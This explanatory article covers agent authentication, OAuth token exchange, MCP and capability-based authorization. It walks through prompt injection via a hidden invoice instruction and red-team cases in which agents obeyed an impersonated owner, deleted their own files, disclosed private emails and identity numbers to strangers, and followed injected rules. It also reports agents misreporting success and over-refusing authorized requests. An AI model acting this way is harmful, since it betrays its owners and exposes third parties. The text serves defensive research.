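# Authentication, tool permissions and delegated authority for AI agents

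## Basic concepts of agent identity, credentials and permissions

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, run code or move money. Most tools need a credential such as a password, key or token, and the authority behind it usually belongs to the person who set the task or the company that runs the agent. Work on agent identity and delegated authority deals with how a service can establish which agent is making a request and on whose behalf, how to limit what each tool call may do, and how to keep authority from growing as one agent hands work to another. Most of the concepts are older than language models and come from the time-shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s and from web login systems.

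Much more software now acts this way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories from November 2024 to February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

A simple example illustrates most of the concepts. Maria, a finance clerk, asks an assistant to read September's invoices and pay those under 500 euros. The assistant is an agent with two tools, one that opens the invoices and one that orders payments from the company's bank account. One invoice, for 420 euros, contains instructions to pay a new account, hidden in text such as white letters on a white page. Maria would not notice the hidden text, but the invoice tool extracts it with the rest of the page, and the assistant sends the bank a payment order for the new account.

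### One request, as the bank receives it

The bank's payment service receives a short request to pay 420 euros from the company's account to a given account number, along with a credential. The request doesn't include Maria's instruction or the invoice.

Authentication establishes who or what is making the request. Authorization determines whether that requester may perform this action, here a payment of this amount, from this account, to this payee. The bank may have excellent evidence that the request came from the company's assistant but no evidence that the assistant may pay a stranger. Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

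Both questions concern principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that established much of the field's vocabulary, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence the unit of accountability. In discussions of AI agents, the term covers any person, organisation, agent or service that can hold authority and be accountable for how it is used. Maria and her employer are both principals, and the assistant can be one too if it has an identity with its own credentials. Security engineers call an identity that belongs to software a non-human identity.

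The credential determines whether the bank can tell Maria and the assistant apart. Under impersonation, the assistant uses Maria's identity, so its requests appear to the bank to come from her. Under delegation, Maria gives the assistant part of her authority, and both identities stay visible. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for trading one token for another, makes this distinction and adds that an issuer can limit impersonation in scope or time, or to a single use. Even with these limits, the bank can't apply a rule such as "assistants may not pay new accounts", and its log will record that Maria made the payment.

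Permission escalation means gaining or using authority beyond what somebody granted for the task. The payment to the new account is an example, even though nobody stole a password or broke into a server. The assistant could already order payments, but Maria's task covered only some of them.

### Tokens, signatures and the OAuth flow

The crude way to give the assistant access is to share Maria's password with it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords. The application has to store the password, usually in readable form. It can access everything the password protects for as long as the password works. The user can't cut off one application without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes the whole account.

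OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a piece of data that the application presents with a request to prove that somebody granted it access. The standard has four roles. In Maria's case the resource owner, or user, is Maria (strictly, her company, for which she acts), the client is the assistant, the authorization server is the bank's login service, and the resource server is the payment service. The usual flow runs as follows:

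1. The assistant asks for access by sending Maria's browser to the authorization server.
2. Maria logs in there and approves. The browser brings a code back to the assistant as evidence of her approval.
3. The assistant sends the code to the authorization server and authenticates itself.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The assistant sends the token to the payment service with its request.
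6. The payment service checks the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

The assistant never receives Maria's password. The token has a lifetime and a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers. Jones and colleagues note that scope values and their meanings are specific to each service, so a scope can only be as narrow as the service's designers made it. If the bank offers "read balance" and "make payments", Maria has to pick one of those, because no bank will have defined a scope for "September's invoices under 500 euros" in advance.

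The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so an agent can keep working long after its user has left. In OAuth's client credentials grant, typically used by software acting on its own behalf, the client authenticates as itself and no user takes part. An agent that pays invoices this way has its own identity, but nothing in that exchange connects the payment to Maria.

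A payment service can check a token by looking it up in a database or, if the token contains the relevant data and a digital signature, by verifying the signature. The issuer computes the signature, a short value, from the data using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the data. The check fails if even one character of the data has changed, so an assistant can't edit its own token from "read balance" to "make payments" without the service detecting it.

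The signature proves who issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but not who is presenting it. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. The companion standard, *Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines these as tokens that any party in possession of them can use, so a copy in a log file works as well as the original. A sender-constrained token is tied to a key, and the presenter must also prove possession of that key. But Gallo (2026) points out in *Proof-of-Continuity* that this binding establishes who may present the token, not whether a particular use follows from the request the holder is processing. In Maria's case, the rightful holder presents the token, so protection against theft does not help.

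### The Model Context Protocol

OAuth governs access to a service, but it doesn't specify how an agent learns that the service offers, for example, a payment function, or how to call it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides a common interface for discovering and calling such tools. The project's own release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits.

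Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of component: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that Maria uses, and it coordinates the language model. Servers offer tools; one server might handle the invoice archive and another payments. For each server, the host runs a client that connects only to that server. The host presents the available tools to the model, and the model produces a tool's name and arguments. The client sends these to the server as a request, and the server's response is added to the text from which the model continues. The sample request in the release post calls a tool named "search" with the single argument "otters", and includes the protocol version and a name for the client. The client supplies this name itself, so the name doesn't authenticate anyone. MCP has separate authorization rules, which build on OAuth.

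The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. It also says that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This isolation protects against spying by a server, but Maria's problem arises because the invoice server can still affect the payment server through the model. The invoice server returns a document, the host adds it to the model's input, and the model then produces a call to the payment server.

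As of the July 2026 version, the header of the web request includes the tool's name, so a gateway in front of the server can allow or block a call without reading the message body. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can allow or block all payments but cannot distinguish a known supplier's account from a new one.

(MCP also uses the word "capabilities", for the features that a client or server declares it supports. These are unrelated to capabilities in the security sense, which come next.)

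### Least privilege, complete mediation and capabilities

Security engineers still start from Saltzer and Schroeder's principles when deciding how narrow the assistant's authority should be and how often to check it. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to inspect when something goes wrong. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Shortcuts such as reusing an earlier approval are suspect because the permissions may have changed.

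For agents, complete mediation requires an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each request. Surapani and colleagues therefore analyze individual tool calls, and argue for authorizing each action separately instead of granting broad trust at the start.

Under a third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, access should be denied unless there are explicit grounds for permitting it, even in cases nobody anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that mistakes are easier to notice under this default. A supplier left off a list of permitted payees will complain within the month, but if a fraudster is left off a list of forbidden payees, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody notices. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and an agent that had to ask for permission at every step would be of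 little use to Maria.

Systems record permissions in two broad ways. An access control list is stored with an object and names the principals who may use it. Alternatively, a program holds a capability, which is an unforgeable token or label that names a resource and permits a stated use of it. Capabilities date from the design of multi-user computers in the mid-1960s. In that design, each computation ran with a list of capabilities, and each entry pointed to one object and stated whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program reached an object by choosing an entry from its list.

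Capabilities differ from ambient authority, which a program holds in the background and which applies automatically to whatever the program names. An assistant has ambient authority if it holds a general payment token and can put any account number into the request. Capabilities can also be attenuated, which means that a holder can narrow the authority in a token before passing it on, and it cannot be widened again. For example, a holder who may read and write a file can pass on only the right to read it.

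### Hardy's compiler and the confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about a lost billing file. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* presents it as a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, was in a system directory called SYSX. Its operators wanted it to collect statistics in a file in that directory, so they gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

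Every piece of software had worked as designed. Hardy considers the obvious fixes, all of which are bad. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to write output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might be entitled to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

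Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission over SYSX and the permissions of the user who started it, and couldn't specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of the two, but some applications soon proved to need more than two, and files were not the only things with permissions. Capabilities solve the problem because the compiler holds one for the statistics file and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability for that file and so can't supply one. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

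Gallo gives the condition in exact form. Let a privilege be a pair $(o, r)$ of an operation and a resource, and let $Priv(p)$ be the set of privileges of principal $p$. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ such that:

- $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$: the user lacks the privilege;
- $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$: the deputy has it;
- $U$ sends a request to $D$;
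- as a consequence of the request, $D$ executes $(o, r)$.

For the compiler, $o$ is "write" and $r$ is the billing file. In Maria's case, the condition may well fail if $U$ is Maria, since a finance clerk may be entitled to pay new suppliers. It holds if $U$ is whoever wrote the hidden text, because that person can't order payments from the company's account but the assistant can, and the text causes it to do so. But then an invoice has to count as a request, and its author as a user of a system that they never logged in to. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading a web page, similarly describes the classical problem as uncertainty about which principal the deputy is serving, and the agent's case as uncertainty about what the principal intended.

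Hardy's remedy doesn't fully work here either. The Tymshare user knew which file should receive the output and could hand over a capability for it. Maria asked an assistant to read the invoices because she doesn't know the account numbers. She could give it a capability for each supplier already in the company's records, which would block the payment to the new account but also the first payment to any honest new supplier.

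### Why language models make this harder

The hidden text is an example of prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page or tool result. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration across applications in 2023. The paper attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, because a web page author's right to decide what the page contains does not include a right to redefine the task of a user whose agent reads it.

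A conventional program keeps the two kinds of authority apart because its instructions are in the code and the invoice is in a data field. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's next action as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t),$$

where $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of all actions and tool results so far, and $M_t$ is the agent's stored memory. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples the action from a probability distribution. Maria's instruction enters through $p$ and the invoice through $Tr_{t-1}$, but both are text in a single context, and either can shift the distribution. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an explanation from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC): inside the model there is no distinction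 between data and instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". (A token in this sense is a fragment of text and has nothing to do with access tokens.) The NCSC's own example, which The Record reported, is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it.

Agents need to follow some of the instructions in incoming text, so a filter that removed all of them would not be a solution. For example, an invoice may ask the payer to quote a reference number, and the assistant should do so. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point to tool documentation, which is outside text meant to change what the agent does. They compare this to programs that load new code while running. Browsers handle that by tracking where each script came from and confining it, but agents don't yet have a dependable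 equivalent of either measure. Harmful text also doesn't always look like an instruction. An invoice with a false account number in the usual place could produce the same payment without any hidden text.

Least privilege is hard to apply for a different reason: the model makes up its plan as it goes. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent's task isn't known until somebody types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The right policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change while untrusted text from the page is already in the model's context. Wiping the context is safe, but the agent loses its work. In Maria's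 case, a person or a program has to turn one sentence into rules about folders, payees and amounts. If a model does this after reading the invoices, the hidden text can influence the rules as well.

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that relying on the model itself to check authorization can give guarantees. If a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, attackers can search for inputs that fall into the remaining 1%. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than count on a cure. "Inherently" is a strong word for systems that are changing this fast, but it still seems right to me as a design assumption, because the designers of a payment system can't wait for the question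 to be settled.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) builds that assumption into its threat model. The application holds real authority, such as a payment key, and the model is an untrusted planner outside the trust boundary. The attacker controls content but no code, and wants to trigger a tool call with chosen arguments, such as one that redirects a payout to another account. The paper assumes that the injection succeeds and examines whether the surrounding software executes the call.

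Maria's payment order comes from the right assistant, carries a valid token whose scope includes payments, and is for less than 500 euros. To block it, an enforcement point would need a list of accounts that the company already pays, or a record that this account number came from the text of an invoice and that no one at the company had confirmed it.

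## The Agents of Chaos experiment on impersonating an agent's owner

Maria's assistant took its task from Maria, and the harmful text reached it through an invoice. An attacker could also write to the assistant directly and claim to be Maria. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers' attempts at this and other attacks on running agents in February 2026. The operators of a fleet of health-care agents later used the cases as their list of threats.

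### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat channels, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat platform Discord. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server. Each agent had a virtual machine and an email account. It could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit every file in its workspace, including those containing its instructions.

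Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its machine. Everyone else was a non-owner but could write to the agent through the same Discord channels and email address. OpenClaw adds the instruction files, including a profile of the owner, to the model's input at every turn. The agent therefore had a description of its owner but no credential to check, so only the model's own judgment could prevent a stranger from using the shell.

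Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The paper reports eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents mostly resisted.

### The same name in two channels

One researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Discord users can change their display names, but each account's user ID is fixed. Ash noticed that the name and ID didn't match and refused again.

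The researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name Chris. This time Ash accepted the claim and started preparing a system shutdown. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

In the new channel, Ash had no access to the old conversation, including its own warning about this person. It also had no stored user ID for the real Chris, which probably mattered more. In the old channel, Ash could compare messages from "Chris" with earlier ones sent from the same account under another name. This could show that the messages came from one account, but not whose account it was. In the new channel, even if Ash could read the account's ID, it had nothing to compare it with, so it relied on the display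 name and the tone of the conversation.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions so that the check would work across Discord channels. They add that this is harder on platforms without a stable ID. The model would also still be comparing text, which an attacker can write. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of attack worked on ChatGPT and Claude assistants with access to email. When a message body imitated the mail system's own sender details, the assistants named the forged sender as the author. Claude Code, a programming agent, similarly attributed an attacker's post in a workplace chat to the administrator.

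It is more robust to compare the sender's ID with the owner's in the software that receives the message, because that software gets the ID from the platform and not from the message text. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) examined the code of OpenClaw and three related programs in April 2026. OpenClaw checked whether the sender was the owner, but it used the result only to block a few owner-only tools and passed the model just the message text. Ash evidently could see Discord IDs in February, so the version or the Discord connection may have differed. OpenClaw's developers had closed a report about this behaviour as "not planned", because their security policy covers only "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)".

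That objection is reasonable, because the experiment exposed an assistant designed for one person to twenty people trying to break it. But owners do connect these agents to strangers. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks.

### Requests from people who were not the owner

Much of the damage happened without anyone impersonating an owner. The agents Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no connection to their owner's work. Another researcher told the agent Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders, subjects and message numbers, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, Ash also sent the text of nine unrelated emails.

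An agent named Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but it disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. A researcher wanted another agent, Ash, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its entire mail setup. It lost access to its own account, and the email remained on the provider's server.

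The agents also refused many requests. One researcher hid instructions in encoded text and in an image, then tried fake settings and tags that imitated system commands. The agent refused every attempt, including more than 14 variations on the fake tags. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had disclosed its owner's emails, refused to alter them in the mail server's storage.

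A researcher posing as Andy, the owner of the agents Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they confirmed their decision by asking Andy's Discord account. If the story had been true, the impostor would have answered. Doug also rejected the other proofs offered, reasoning that the sender shouldn't define what counts as proof. That reasoning is sound, but it would leave an owner who really had lost their accounts with no way to regain access.

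### What a verified sender would have changed

A reliable check of the sender's identity would have stopped both the takeover of Ash and a later attack in which a researcher posing as Chris had Ash email its contacts a defamatory warning about a named person.

The email disclosures are different because the researcher who obtained the 124 records didn't need to pass as Chris, and Jarvis's visitor said he was working with the owner's team. Verifying the visitor's name would have established who he was, but not whether he was allowed to read the owner's mail. These agents lacked a rule about what each non-owner may access and a mechanism to enforce it.

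In another case, verifying the sender and checking a list of permissions might not have prevented the attack. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a web page that the non-owner could edit. When he later added rules, Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked. To catch this, the software would have to track who wrote each instruction, not just who sent the latest message. Shapira and colleagues accordingly class prompt injection as a structural weakness that an authentication layer would not remove.

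A commercial product had a similar weakness. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, tested an assistant that fixes bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub records which account wrote each report and whether that account may change the code. Yet when a report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as authoritative, even if the account that wrote it had no permission to change the code. The assistant's developers argued that anyone who tags a report for it consents to whatever it does next, but an attacker could hide text from the person doing the tagging. The tests date from 2025 and used the open models of that time.

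Siu and colleagues measured the difference between knowing who sent a request and knowing what the sender is allowed to do. Their benchmark has 135 pairs of office scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the model should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other, so a model that always agrees or always refuses scores zero. In 45 pairs, a verified employee asks for something, such as a file from the personnel folder, that their role allows in one scenario and forbids in the other.

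Without any information about the sender, ten models got both halves right in an average of 4.9% of those 45 pairs. Giving them the sender's verified address made no significant difference, but giving them a list of what the sender is allowed to do raised the average to 51.8%.

Even with the list, the models weren't reliable. Across all 135 pairs, they refused 86% of unauthorized requests when given both the permissions and a label showing who wrote each document, up from 40%. They still failed to complete 37% of the authorized ones, sometimes because the file merely sounded sensitive. Some of these failures came from the test's limit of five turns. The models date from spring 2026, so newer ones may do better.

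### What case studies without controls can show

Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that weaknesses exist, which takes one successful attack. They did not estimate failure rates, and readers can't calculate them from the paper because the team didn't document every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded.

The cases also can't establish what caused each result. Unlike the old channel, Ash's new one was private, had no history and carried no warning about the researcher. Any of these differences could have changed the result. The agent that fell for the false Chris ran on Kimi and the two that rejected the false Andy ran on Claude, but they faced different attacks, so the cases don't show that Claude is harder to fool than Kimi.

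*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a way to close this gap. Coding agents rebuild a reported incident with synthetic data, then run it alongside control versions that change the suspected cause. A program checks what happened to the system, because agents in the Shapira study sometimes reported success when they had failed. For Ash, one useful control would be the same private request under an unfamiliar name. Another would be the same request under the name Chris, with the real owner's ID in the instructions. Each would be repeated many times.

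### How often models accept false claims

Later studies do give rates, which depend heavily on the form of the claim. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chat models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The user then asked each model to write a test to distinguish developers from ordinary users. Claude declined, and ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that the answers couldn't prove identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote the questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers relied on public information. Qwen and Mistral wrote that this gave the user no new privileges. The evidence is weak because it rests mostly on the models' own descriptions and the study is small.

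*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) covers far more models, 45 in all. It placed a false claim of authority, worded as a routine institutional notice, in the models' stored memory and ran at least 150 trials per condition. Anthropic's models never carried out the requested action in more than 2,400 trials, but a different technique, which blended the request into its context, did get past them. For two older OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, the claim raised the rate of compliance by 77 and 88 percentage points (the data from the individual o3 trials no longer exists to check). The paper also found that every model carried out a casual request with no claim of authority, as long as nothing prohibited it. That fits the behaviour of Doug and Mira, who had no rule against helping strangers.

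Models do much worse when the attacker imitates a message from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) inserted fake user messages into agents' input and counted how often the agents did what the messages asked. The real and fake requests came from the same pool of tasks, to keep ordinary safety refusals out of the count. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

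A model can doubt the claim "I am your developer", but a fake user message, or the name Chris at the top of a private channel, looks like part of the setting, which may be why it works so much better. Clear labels from the surrounding software seem to help. Siu and colleagues told ten models to trust only genuine sender labels and permissions, then planted false ones inside documents. The models followed the false ones in 25 of 300 runs, and six of the models never did. An adaptive attacker might succeed more often than these simple forgeries did.

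### Forged authority between agents

Agents also take instructions and approvals from other agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model tested ran a harmful program when another agent asked it to, so an attacker could use a tool through any agent that had access to it. That result is more than a year old, but newer systems are still influenced by labels that anyone can fake.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied orchestrators, which are agents that divide a task among subagents. Each subagent had a label that could give its model, its tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family, and in some runs the labels were false. One of the four subagents had a harmful goal. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained that subagent's answer. When another subagent contradicted the harmful answer,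 the orchestrator still acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Such open contradictions were uncommon, and the harmful subagent was contradicted but kept its authority in 760 of 27,826 runs. Of three defences, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested forged approvals in a chain where one agent researches a task, another reviews it and a third carries it out. When the forged approval was in a document that the researching agent retrieved, the reviewer never approved an unsafe task, but the forgery caused it to block about half of the legitimate tasks. An extra model call that removed claims of approval before the review cut this to 7%.

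The team then replaced the reviewer with a program that approved everything. Without further checks, every unsafe action went through. The defence combined a signature on each approval with a separate list of permitted actions, which the last agent's software checked before acting. Together they blocked every unsafe action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports a similar result for a tool that requires valid proof of approval. Models varied in how often they requested actions on false authority, but the tool rejected every invalid proof. Safin and colleagues also gave the attacker the signing key. Signatures alone then blocked no unsafe actions, because the forged approvals had valid signatures, but the list still blocked them all.

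## Delegation tokens built on OAuth and OpenID Connect

To check a request against a list of permissions, a service must identify whose permissions apply. When an agent uses its user's own access token, the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed tokens that would let the service verify that the requester is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person authorized the action.

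The design extends OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth. Anyone who clicks "sign in with Google" on another company's website is using OpenID Connect. Google is then the OpenID Provider, the service that checks who the user is and issues an ID token with information about them.

### Three tokens and how a service checks them

For Maria and her assistant, the design would work like this:

1. Maria logs in to an OpenID Provider, perhaps one that her employer runs, and receives an ID token.
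2. She registers the assistant with the provider as her delegate. The assistant's vendor could do this in the background when she creates it.
3. She issues a delegation token that authorizes the assistant to pay invoices for her.
4. The assistant presents the tokens to the bank, which verifies them before granting access.

| Token | Where it comes from | What it contains | What the service checks |
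|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID Provider issues and signs it | Information about the user, as in an everyday login | The provider's signature |
| Agent-ID token | The user registers the agent with the provider; the agent's owner holds its keys | An identifier and, optionally, the agent's documentation, abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | Whether the token and its claims about the agent are genuine |
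| Delegation token | The user issues and signs it | References to both ID tokens, the permissions, an expiry time or a way to check for revocation, and optionally the agent's goal and an address for logs | The user's signature, both references, whether the token is still valid and whether it covers the request |

The references can be hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The hashes prevent anyone from combining Maria's delegation token with another agent's ID token. A thief could still copy all three tokens, so the bank should also make the assistant prove that it holds its key.

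The user's signature is the most unusual part of the design, because in ordinary OAuth the authorization server issues the token and the user only clicks a button. Maria's signature would be better evidence that she knowingly granted the permissions, but she would need a signing key, which few finance clerks have. South and colleagues suggest that model vendors could act as OpenID Providers, or partner with one, without changing anything for the user. But if the vendor also kept Maria's key, her signature would prove only that the vendor's software had signed for her.

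The agent-ID token can be useful even when there is no attack. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and provides the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. An agent-ID token that listed this limitation would have let the portal flag the video for human review. This works only if the list is accurate, and an owner can sign a list that is out of date.

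### Exchanging the user's token instead of reusing it

Most agents have nothing like these three tokens. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which an agent calls a customer database with an employee's OAuth token. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list while the employee is asleep, the security log will show only an ordinary export by an authorized employee.

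The remedy is older than these agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, has been a stable standard since January 2020. Under this standard, the assistant sends the authorization server a subject token for Maria and an actor token for itself. It can also specify which service it wants to use and with what scope. The server applies its own policy and, if it agrees, issues a new token. The data in that token might look like this:

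```json
{
  "iss": "bank-login-service",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1790848800,
  "scope": "make_payments",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

The first three entries are the issuer, the audience (the service that should accept the token) and the expiry time. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:00 UTC on 1 October 2026. "sub" identifies the subject, Maria, whose authority the assistant is using, and "act" identifies the actor, the assistant.

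If the assistant reused Maria's own token, the "act" entry would be missing. The entry lets the bank apply a rule such as "assistants may not pay new accounts", record both identities in its log, and block the assistant without locking Maria out. Without such a rule, the 420 euros would still go to the new account, because the "make_payments" scope covers the order.

The bank's server issues this token, so the token records the server's decision that the assistant may act for Maria. It does not prove that Maria approved this particular use, but her signature on a delegation token would.

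### From a sentence to an access rule

South and colleagues distinguish two ways to limit what a token permits. Task scoping specifies what an agent may do, such as draft a financial report, while resource scoping specifies what it may read or change. They build on resource scoping because conventional software can enforce a rule such as "this folder is read-only" without interpreting anything, so the rule holds even if an attacker has tricked the model.

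Languages for writing such rules already exist. XACML, for example, expresses access policies in structured text that programs can read. But the policies can become long, they often have to change from one system to the next, and few users could write one.

South and colleagues therefore have a language model write the first version of the policy. In their example, a user asks that the agent be allowed to read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model writes a policy that lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to "financials2023". The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Ordinary access control software then enforces it, and the company can keep every version for its auditors.

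Much depends on the user's review of the policy. The sample policy denies access to one folder by name, so if somebody later creates "financials2024", the agent may be able to open it. South and colleagues warn about this problem and about mistranslations that a reviewer misses, which become more likely as policies get longer. Omissions are probably harder to catch than errors. Maria's instruction would produce a rule for September's invoices and a limit of 500 euros. Her instruction doesn't mention payees, so the policy might not either, and she would have to notice that a rule was missing.

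An attacker can also target the translation, since prompt injection could make the model write or accept a policy broader than the user intended. South and colleagues recommend keeping permission instructions apart from ordinary conversation. In Maria's case, it would be safest to write and approve the rules before the assistant opens any invoice. South and colleagues left testing the translation step to later work, so their paper gives no error rate for it.

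### Consent during a long task

In OAuth's usual flow, the user consents once, and the application can then keep working without them. This suits a calendar application that does the same few things every day, but an agent often learns what access it needs only as it works.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that different routes to the same goal can involve different files and outside services, so approval for one route doesn't necessarily cover another. For example, an assistant preparing a report could process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another company. Approvals can also become outdated if the recipient's details change or the user withdraws permission while a message is still in a queue.

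*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth working group met several times in September 2026 to examine whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software agents act with less direct human involvement.

A policy can require the agent to ask the user for approval again during the task before doing anything that the policy neither allows nor forbids. But people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". To avoid this, South and colleagues would let rules handle routine requests and prompt the user only for rare or sensitive ones. Someone still has to decide which requests need a prompt, and the fraudulent invoice shows how hard that is. It was for an unremarkable amount below Maria's limit, so a rule requiring approval for large payments would not have flagged it.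 A rule requiring approval for new payees would have flagged it, but would also prompt the user for every honest new supplier.

Many agent programs show their own confirmation box before a sensitive tool call. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, does not accept a click in such a box as authorization. It requires a grant from the authorization server that the service can verify. The server could, for example, notify Maria on her phone through CIBA, an existing OpenID protocol. If the bank wrote the notification from the payment order, Maria would see the new account number even if the assistant had described the payment as routine.

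CIBA doesn't fit this use perfectly. Kasselman and colleagues note that it only covers requests that the client starts, while an agent's service may turn out to need the user's confirmation halfway through a task. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, has a closely related working group draft on what should happen when a policy can't authorize an action until somebody approves it. A standard way to pause and ask would make such approvals easier to build, but it wouldn't make people read the requests more carefully.

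### When one agent passes work to another

The three tokens describe one user, one agent and one service. If the assistant hands the payments to a second agent, Maria's delegation token doesn't identify that agent.

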